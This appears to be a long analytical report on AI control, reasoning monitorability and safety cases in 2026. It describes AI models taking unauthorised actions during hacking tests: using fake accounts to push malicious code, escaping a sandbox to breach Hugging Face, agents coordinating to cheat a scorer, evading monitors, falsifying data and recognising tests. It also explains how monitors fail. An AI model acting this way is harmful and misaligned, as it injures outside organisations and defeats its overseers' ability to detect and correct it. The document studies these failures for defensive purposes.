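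AISI found these abilities by asking models to use them, so its results don't show how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. The results do show that models have less need to write out their reasoning, so monitoring depends more on their habit of doing so. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also reported that their latest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, helps explain the trend. The researchers tracked two abilities that make monitoring harder: reasoning without writing it down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written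 by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

This supports the argument from shared abilities more strongly than the example of a skilled hacker in a sandbox does. Developers lower perplexity to make models better at everything. If the same progress improves silent reasoning, monitors will lose information with each generation even if nobody trains a model to hide anything. The loss of OpenAI's models has also been falling much faster since early 2026, so monitors could soon lose more information.

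Findings on how well models can control their reasoning have changed within a year. By March 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when they knew that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but all of them had less when they reasoned for longer. AISI's later tests also found that control declines with longer reasoning, which still helps monitoring. Their other results are less reassuring, and a developer that relied on the March result without retesting would now be overconfident.

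### A range in which monitoring still works

Defenders of control measures can argue that monitoring need not work forever, because there is a useful range in which models can do valuable work, including safety research, but can't defeat the people watching them. AISI interviewed 25 experts for its May 2026 report. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI's summary of that report, concluded that existing techniques largely worked well on the models of the time and that developers could still gain from applying them more widely. Even after the December results, AISI considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

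Long tasks favour the defender because a monitor has to notice only one step of a harmful plan. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed, independently of the others, the whole plan goes unnoticed 12 percent of the time, so even a mediocre monitor can be a good defence against a complicated attack. But if the chance per step rises to 99 percent, the whole plan goes unnoticed 82 percent of the time. Monitoring could therefore hold up well for several generations of models and then get much worse after a modest gain in stealth.

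Monitors also improve, because a developer can use its newest model as the monitor. A gain in hacking skill that helps the agent attack then also helps the monitor recognise an attack. This helps when the monitor has the evidence but might misunderstand it, and not when the evidence is missing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes reasoning monitoring as dependent on five conditions that must all hold, including that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition had an independent 95 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 77 percent of the time. A perfect monitor would raise that to 81 percent, because the other four conditions could still fail.

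Developers may be able to reverse some losses of monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training models to write more informative reasoning improved monitorability in several settings, including for models in which it had already declined. The paper treats missing information as an especially acute problem, since no monitor can learn anything from reasoning that adds nothing to the prompt. It doesn't establish whether the gains would last through further training or hold against a model that adapts to evade the monitor. The method is a promising way to extend the range in which monitoring is useful, but developers can't count on it until someone tests both cases.

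Defenders can also test their safeguards thousands of times, whereas a misaligned model might get few chances to practise against the real ones. But practice attacks are only useful if they resemble real ones, and before deployment developers have no real examples of the conduct they want to catch, so they have to invent some. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), AISI found that the same monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range, just as FAR.AI couldn't predict from random jailbreak trials how well its experts would do.

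Defenders say much less about where the useful range ends. The closest thing to an estimate is in AISI's May report, which rated more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. A rating of "likely" means a 55 to 75 percent chance that the problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The ratings don't cover models far beyond human ability. Taylor, the lead author, gave a more personal view of oversight in the spring of 2026, calling it "not great, not terrible", and thought researchers might be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what was coming.

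Full automation of AI research is a stage of development and not a date, and it is a bad place to start worrying, because the ratings concern what happens before it. A developer could get a more practical estimate by comparing how much thinking a model can do silently with how much a particular harm requires. Imagine that planning a serious act of sabotage takes a skilled person 16 hours of thought, that the best model can do one hour's worth without writing, and that this limit doubles every six months. A model could then plan the whole thing silently after

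log₂(16 / 1) = 4 doublings, or two years.

If the planning takes only four hours, the developer has one year. These numbers are made up, and silent reasoning about mathematics may be a poor guide to silent planning. But the calculation shows what defenders would have to measure to estimate how wide the range is, instead of just hoping it is wide. It also shows that the range ends at different times for different harms, and has already ended for any harm that takes almost no thought.

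### Layers that fail together

Developers usually answer doubts about any one measure by adding others. Suppose that a sandbox, a monitor that reads actions and a monitor that reads reasoning each miss 10 percent of dangerous attempts. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same attempt is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Now add a 5 percent chance of some single cause that defeats all three at once. The total becomes

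0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051, or about 5.1 percent.

The shared cause makes the defence about 50 times as likely to fail. It also changes what is worth fixing.

| Defence | Chance that every layer misses |
|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared cause | 0.1% |
| Three layers, 5% shared cause | 5.1% |
| Four layers, 5% shared cause | 5.0% |
| Three layers that each miss 5%, with a 5% shared cause | 5.0% |
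| Three layers, 1% shared cause | 1.1% |

If three layers of safeguards have a 5 percent chance of being disabled by the same cause, adding a fourth layer or halving every layer's miss rate makes almost no difference. Lowering that chance to 1 percent removes most of the risk. Such a cause can disable layers that look completely unrelated, whereas a model's refusals and a classifier overlap because one cleverly worded request is harder for both to spot.

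Such causes are hard to find in advance because testing each layer separately won't reveal them. Two monitors built on the same model may miss the same things. If a model gets better at reasoning without writing out its steps, every layer that reads its text becomes weaker. Taylor wants researchers to find out which monitoring methods are likely to fail for the same reasons. AISI recommends keeping some sources of evidence out of training so that developers have an independent check. One candidate is the model's internal activity, which developers can examine without relying on what the model writes. AISI considers the simpler tools for reading this activity ready for some uses, but thinks the field as a whole is too immature to make up for losses elsewhere.

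### Three kinds of failure in the 2026 tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had taken unauthorised actions against real organisations and people. Models defeated the relevant control measure in only one case. In the others, the measure was absent or someone had set it up wrongly. The incidents are therefore mixed evidence on whether control measures can hold capable models, though people have cited them as proof that they can't.

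The AISI incident belongs to the first kind. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to find out what a model could do for an attacker. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 for Claude Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in the most serious sequence, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code.

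The model used access that the testers had given it and didn't escape its sandbox, according to AISI's account in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The incident is strong evidence that a model can behave badly, but very little evidence about whether monitoring or containment would have stopped it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* recounts that AISI noticed unusual network traffic and the developer rejected the code. These fairly ordinary safeguards worked without relying on the model's written reasoning, so a decline in the quality of that reasoning would not have disabled them.

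At Anthropic, the measure existed but someone had misconfigured it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The company later found a fourth, from January. In each, the prompt told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, so the model didn't have to break out of anything. In the three incidents Anthropic first reported, the models got into the real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

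These cases also show how one cause can disable several layers. Because everyone believed the environment was sealed, it seemed safe to run the models without their usual safeguards. The models got the same belief from the prompt and then treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It mostly reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only afterwards. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by the time of its report had detected the intrusion.

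The misconfiguration suggests that the same careless mistake does more damage as models improve. Mythos 5 used the open connection to publish a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, whereas a weak model would have done little with the access. But a weak model could have used the same connection, so the incident doesn't support the claim that better models defeat better measures.

Anthropic's follow-up investigation also bears on how far to trust written reasoning. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it had claimed too much about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only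 when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the conduct to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task.

It also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live monitors reliably blocked the behaviour. A separate set of monitors, which review reasoning after the fact, caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one because they accepted the model's account of where it was. This supports the worry about monitoring, since a monitor that accepts a model's reasoning without checking it can repeat the model's mistakes. The result is more troubling because the evidence doesn't show that the model set out to deceive anyone.

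However, more capable models did not always behave worse. In simulated versions of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Control measures have less to prevent if training makes models less inclined to misbehave. But Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising the test. Anthropic itself is cautious because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

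Both organisations have made substantial fixes. AISI paused its riskiest tests. It also tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and ends the run. It also asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. These are good remedies for missing or misconfigured safeguards, and most would be worth having however capable the next model is.

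Safeguards are less certain to help when a model can defeat them, as OpenAI's models did in July when they broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of all the incidents, this one most directly supports the argument from shared abilities, because the models escaped using the hacking skills being tested. One case can't show how often this will happen, but it does show that developers can't rely on a correctly sealed sandbox alone to contain a model near a hacking threshold. Anthropic now has its models probe their own sandboxes for weaknesses before others can exploit them, which helps as long as the models report what they find.

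## OpenAI's Astra: a threshold crossed in 2026

OpenAI began to suspect that Astra, its next major model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity less than four weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. It confirmed this on 1 September 2026 and released the model two days later. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, so it was the first real test of the most demanding part of the company's framework.

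### The Hugging Face incident

The models in the incident were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox with the safety filters off to measure the models' full capability. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that only a few staff used and it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model of similar scale, was also involved.

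Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible; 198 had never been solved by any model. Agents went looking for the answers. On 8 July they reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they expected to find solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings of a six-day investigation at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board. They had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

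OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, patched it, and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were on the internet the next day. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July and disclosed its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

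Astra had no part in the break-in. However, on 19 July a different unreleased model from the Astra family gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's infrastructure during a separate test. Because that model's post-training differed from Astra's, its conduct is weak evidence of how Astra would behave, but the incident is still a reason to take Astra's hacking ability seriously.

### The missing monitor

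OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated them on internal deployments and its main training runs and had not covered every run that involved tools. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said nobody was monitoring the research model because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

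This admission is serious because, in any scheme based on capability thresholds, the estimate of a model's ability determines which safeguards are switched on. If the estimate is too low, the model will lack safeguards it needs.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is believable, since the models often reasoned explicitly about trying to deceive the scorer. But people had received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests went on. An earlier page would have helped only if they had reacted differently. In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The more valuable change may therefore be a new rule that, after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

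OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the incident. It has three pieces of evidence:

- Its filters would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe.
- The software and instructions that customers' agents run with can cut a model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold.
- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked.

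The last two come from preliminary experiments. The technical report claimed only that the safeguards would have *detected* the activity, and the claim that they would have *prevented* it appeared in September.

A 100-fold reduction is large, but there were a lot of agents. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked systems outside its task in 56 percent of runs without safeguards. If the reduction brought that down to 0.56 percent, 1,200 agents would still produce about

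1,200 × 0.0056 = 7 attacks

before the filters and the reviewing model had their turn. One success could be enough when agents share what they find.

Even if the claim is right, it doesn't address the problem that caused the incident, which is that a developer has to turn the filters off to measure hacking ability. The filters would have worked because they block attacks, which ExploitGym's tasks require. The claim therefore offers some reassurance about customers' use of the model, but very little about the next capability test.

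### Suspicion and slowdown

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert judgement.

The definition depends on zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

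1. With no human intervention, it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems in the real world.
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

OpenAI tightened its safeguards before it knew whether Astra had crossed the threshold, much as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's tool use, including during training and testing.

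On 18 August OpenAI described a broader slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, so the slowdown was not entirely due to the threshold. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, which it no longer considered broad enough.

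### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks using 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score takes the best of five attempts at each flaw. A model that succeeded in half its attempts at each flaw would have a 96.9 percent chance of at least one success in five, and about a 27 percent chance of a perfect score on all 41 (0.969^41).

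A bigger problem is that Astra may have learned about these flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case where the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less output. It also discovered two zero-days during the test, which is closer to what the definition describes than any score on known flaws.

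Twenty flaws in one program are still a narrow sample. ExploitGym covers many more programs and counts only complete attacks that use the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4 percent on it, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

The best evidence came from long trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

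In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

That makes the Critical label less clear-cut than the perfect score suggests. The definition requires "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's expert trials covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular's result might mean that its targets were harder, or that Astra does better with the 64 helper agents and long running times that OpenAI allowed. OpenAI was still right to apply the label, because capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and Astra succeeded twice with no human guidance.

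### What the safeguard figures measure

In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's main comparisons between Astra and the previous model were as follows.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests disguised by jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 56% | 0% |
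| Tried to get around a warning or restriction at work | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misconduct flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

A refusal rate of 91.5 percent means that 8.5 percent of the disguised requests got past the model's training. If ten such requests were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 59 percent. Classifiers then screen the answer, so an attacker's real chance is lower, but the refusal rate isn't enough to calculate how much lower. The comparison with Sol may overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI says it built its fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, so their low scores were expected. However, half of those prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used in training.

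The 0 percent figure comes from a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding systems, where a model could steal the answer. It didn't train Astra on copies of this test, so the improvement over Sol probably reflects a real change in behaviour. But the test has only two kinds of planted target, and Astra often speculated in its reasoning about whether the task was meant to be impossible. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

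OpenAI's monitoring figures cover compute and speed, but not how reliably the monitors catch problems. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, which is substantial, but a monitor can use that much compute and still miss things. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, and its written reasoning gave them less useful information than Sol's had. OpenAI says it won't let the usefulness of that reasoning for monitoring decline past a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said what the limit is.

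OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a problem, which may be some time after the problem starts. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a pause could come an hour after the flag. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one compromised machine to administrator access across several clusters, so an hour would have been soon enough, but it might not be for a faster model. OpenAI has not published how often it meets its 30-minute target.

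For customers, the monitor runs at the same time as the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. Some requests also reach OpenAI with nothing linking them. The monitor can still check these one by one, but it can't track the whole task or pause it automatically.

### Release and the outside tests

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted to a small group of testers. Other vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, requests to build a demonstration exploit succeeded 2.4 percent of the time for ordinary users and 92 percent of the time under Daybreak Blue. Protection against misuse therefore depends heavily on whom OpenAI lets into the programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out that the restriction also blocks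 some legitimate security work.

Four private red-teaming companies looked for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguard rules, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. The company says it has put fixes in place.

AISI's results are the most useful check on the 0 percent figure. The institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

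AISI tested for the same weakness as OpenAI's planted targets, but its result was 12 percent where OpenAI's was 0. Part of the difference is that AISI's original instructions didn't state the rules on internet access. The result is no less worrying for that, since an agent is most likely to cause an accident where its instructions have a gap. AISI's one important reservation is that Astra often suspected the exercise was simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked this out, the result is much weaker evidence about real systems. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card.

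Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. On one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This low rate is weaker evidence of good behaviour because Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples at the two reasoning settings Apollo reported. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

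### Caught in time, or caught late

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the framework led the company to announce a possible crossing before it had proof, stop work that didn't meet the new rules, and release Astra with its most dangerous abilities locked. These steps took time and computing power during a race with well-funded rivals. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak: "Proud that we are erring on the side of caution."

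The same article raises the possibility that the warning came too late, because OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks. Timing matters more at Critical than at any lower level because the framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. Astra was already running inside the company when OpenAI concluded that the model needed those safeguards.

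The research model from July may have reached the threshold before Astra. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is very close to the second condition in its definition. The match is imperfect because many agents worked together and found some exposed passwords. OpenAI has not published an assessment of that model against the threshold, and calls Astra the first model it has designated Critical.

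The favourable account is mostly right about the public release, since the threshold delayed Astra and led to tighter restrictions on it. The critics are more convincing about what happened inside OpenAI, because a break-in at another company did more than any capability evaluation to expose the gaps in isolation and monitoring.

Their complaint that OpenAI judged its own remedy is also fair. OpenAI's 2025 rule was to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out which safeguards would be enough. It decided this in the 25 days between first suspecting that Astra had crossed the threshold and confirming it. It then announced the crossing and the adequacy of the safeguards together, so it never publicly had a confirmed Critical model without sufficient safeguards, which is the situation the halt was meant for. OpenAI published the evidence from outside testers, including the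 unflattering parts. But its own Safety Advisory Group made the recommendation and its leadership made the decision, relying on an internal Safeguards Report that the public has seen only in summary.

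## What a convincing safety argument would need

OpenAI released Astra because its leaders accepted an argument that the safeguards were good enough. Engineers in other dangerous industries write such arguments down as safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to challenge, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. Besides providing test results, the developer has to explain why those results, taken together, mean that the system is safe enough for that use.

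*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six industries in the UK use safety cases. Britain's nuclear regulator publishes its assessment principles, so operators know in advance what sort of evidence it expects. The International Civil Aviation Organization rates each risk on five levels of likelihood and five of severity, and requires worse outcomes to be less likely. Standards for aircraft software also set how much checking a given level of risk requires. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer decides how much checking is enough.

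### Four reasons a model might be safe

Clymer and colleagues illustrate the possible safety arguments with the example of someone who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if that person is an infant, is in jail, or wouldn't steal it even given the chance. An owner who can't judge any of this might rely on the word of a security company's head.

In an inability argument, a developer uses capability evaluations to argue that its model could not cause a catastrophe even if published without restrictions. Clymer and colleagues consider this argument practical and potentially strong enough by itself, but they expect it to fail for very useful models. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

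In a control argument, the developer claims that its safeguards would stop the model from causing harm, even though the model is capable of it. The argument holds only if the model's weights are secure. Clymer and colleagues count measures against malicious users, as well as against the model itself, among these safeguards.

A developer who argues that a model could do harm but won't is making a trustworthiness argument. The developer has to show that the model behaves as intended in a wide range of situations and will continue to do so in untested ones. A rare input might trigger terrible behaviour, or the model might be waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that ruling out these possibilities for advanced models would probably require fundamental research advances.

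Deference, where credible AI advisers vouch for another model, is like taking a security company's word. The problem of trust remains, because the developer first has to show that the advisers are honest.

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer can no longer argue that it is unable to cause that harm. The safety argument then depends on control and trustworthiness, which are harder to show. A tester can show inability by watching the model fail a task that is easier than the dangerous one. To show control, the tester has to work out the best strategy available to an attacker, or to the model, and show that the safeguards defeat it. A model that has crossed a hacking threshold may still be unable to help anyone build a biological weapon, so the inability argument can still hold for that harm.

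### A short safety case for a coding agent

Suppose a developer wants to offer business customers a coding agent that has crossed the developer's threshold for hacking ability. Clymer and colleagues recommend first specifying exactly what the developer will deploy and where, then listing the outcomes it must prevent. In this example, the deployment lasts six months, and the outcome to prevent is a catastrophic cyberattack that would have been unlikely without the agent. The developer's overall claim is that the chance of such an attack is below 0.1 percent.

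The agent could cause harm if someone steals its weights, a customer misuses it, or it attacks something by itself. The developer's safety argument therefore needs the claims below. The evidence given for them is invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will steal the weights | Hired attackers spent a month trying and failed | A government may have better attackers |
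| Customers can't get enough help for a major attack | Expert testers needed 50 hours for each useful answer, and account monitoring caught them first | Someone may find a jailbreak that works for every request |
| Monitoring and containment would stop an attack by the agent | They stopped 98 percent of practice attacks | A real attack may not resemble the practice ones |
| The agent won't try to attack anything outside its task | It didn't in 10,000 tests | It may have recognised the tests |
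| All of this will stay true for six months | Staff retest every month and can withdraw the agent | Users may find better tools or jailbreaks between tests |

More testing does most to reduce doubt about jailbreaks, provided the developer hires better testers or gives them more time. Repeating attacks that have already failed adds little. More testing also somewhat reduces doubt about monitoring, because testers can invent more varied attacks, but they can't be sure they have thought of the one the agent would choose. If models become harder to monitor, last year's results also won't be enough to show that monitoring still works.

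Passing another 10,000 tests would do almost nothing to rule out the possibility that the agent recognises when it is being tested. The developer would learn more by comparing the agent's conduct in tests with its conduct in real use. The developer also cannot test whether a foreign government wants the weights badly enough to assign its best people to stealing them, which is a question for intelligence agencies. Tests run today cannot cover a jailbreak invented four months from now, so the developer can only retest more often or approve a shorter deployment.

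### When one mistake switches off the next protection

The developer in this example at least knows that its model has crossed the threshold. Suppose there is instead a 10 percent chance that a developer has underestimated its model, which it believes to be below the threshold. Suppose also that its safeguards would fail 20 percent of the time on a model that is really above it. If the safeguards are always on, the chance of having a dangerous model with no working protection is

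0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 percent.

But many developers switch on their strongest safeguards only when they think a model needs them. If they underestimate the model, those safeguards stay off, and the chance is the full 10 percent. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI left a research model unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do.

| | Safeguards always on | Underestimate leaves them off |
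|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2% | 10% |
| Safeguards fail half as often | 1% | 10% |
| Underestimates are half as common | 1% | 5% |

Better safeguards make no difference in the right-hand column because nobody has switched them on. Leaving them on all the time reduces the risk fivefold without better tests or better safeguards, but the developer then also has to protect all the models that don't need it.

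Even with the safeguards always on, the 2 percent risk estimate may be too low. If the developer designed the safeguards for the weaker model it thought it had, they might fail half the time instead of a fifth of the time, and the risk would be 5 percent. None of these figures is the chance of a catastrophe, which also requires a person or the model to attempt one.

### How confident to be in a safety case

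A safety case can include a probability without establishing how much to trust it. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun, and such predictions have come true 19 times in 20, the 95 percent describes how reliable the forecasting is, which is separate from the prediction of sun.

With safety cases, that reliability can matter more than the claim. Suppose the developer of the coding agent is 95 percent confident in its argument that the risk is 0.1 percent, and that the risk would be 5 percent if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is

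0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%

Almost three quarters of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Lowering the claimed risk to 0.01 percent would hardly help, even if the confidence stayed the same.

Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0 to estimate confidence in a safety argument. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then assign a probability to each part and combine the probabilities. They tried it on one fragment of a safety case about hacking, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within a day, staff to update the safety case within the next five days, and the company to withdraw the model within one more.

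As an illustration, they assigned probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent to the evidence for these three steps, and further probabilities to the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. Multiplying all the probabilities gave 20 percent confidence in the claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100 percent, gave zero.

They then asked how good the parts would have to be for 95 percent confidence in the whole fragment. It had seven parts, so if all are equally strong and independent, each needs a probability p such that

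p^7 = 0.95, which gives p = 0.993.

A complete safety case has many more parts. With 50 of them at 99.3 percent, multiplication would leave only about 70 percent.

Such a low number can be misleading. If a developer replaces one vague claim with five careful ones, its score goes down because there are more claims to doubt, even though its argument has improved. Multiplication also treats the parts as independent, when several may depend on the same budget and people. And it assumes that every part has to hold, but the coding agent's monitoring doesn't have to work if the agent never tries to attack anything.

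Suppose the doubt is 2 percent about theft, 5 percent about misuse by customers, and 10 percent each about monitoring and the agent's good behaviour. (Leave aside the claim about the six months.) If the last two doubts are independent, both claims fail only 1 percent of the time, and the confidence in the whole case is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 92 percent.

If instead one cause would defeat both arguments, such as an agent that recognises tests and can also avoid the monitor, confidence drops to 84 percent. A backup argument therefore adds much confidence only if the developer can show that it wouldn't fail for the same reason as the main one.

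To estimate the individual probabilities, Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts who judged how likely a given doubt was to be justified. The panel put 67 percent on the doubt that developers have reasons not to shut a model down, and 19 percent on the doubt that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. The estimates typically varied by only about five percentage points over ten runs, so the method is repeatable, but all ten runs could share the same error. On a selected set of forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, though those questions had known answers and nobody can yet check the 19 percent estimate for scheming.

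Some doubts may have no usable probability. A developer can't test a model on kinds of attack nobody has thought of, so it relies on detecting them after release. It then has to estimate how likely its monitoring is to miss an attack it can't describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand or recover from an attack that gets through.

The objection about false precision is therefore largely right. Bloomfield and Rushby, who set out Assurance 2.0, advise caution with absolute figures and recommend them mainly for less critical systems, which frontier models near a threshold are not. The numbers are more useful for deciding what to work on than for approving a release. In the coding example, removing the 5 percent doubt about customers raises confidence by almost five points, while removing the doubt about theft raises it by less than two.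 That ranking holds even if all the figures are somewhat wrong, but the same errors would undermine a rule that approves release at 95 percent.

### Arguing towards the wanted answer

Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the developer's aim is to show that its system is safe. The developer might choose stand-in tasks that are too hard and treat the model's failures as proof that it lacks a dangerous capability. They propose appointing people to look for flaws in the argument, first inside the company and then outside it. They compare this to a trial, where a prosecutor argues the other side, so nobody expects the defence lawyer to be neutral. They cite outside reviewers of a missile defence system who found that it could launch by accident.

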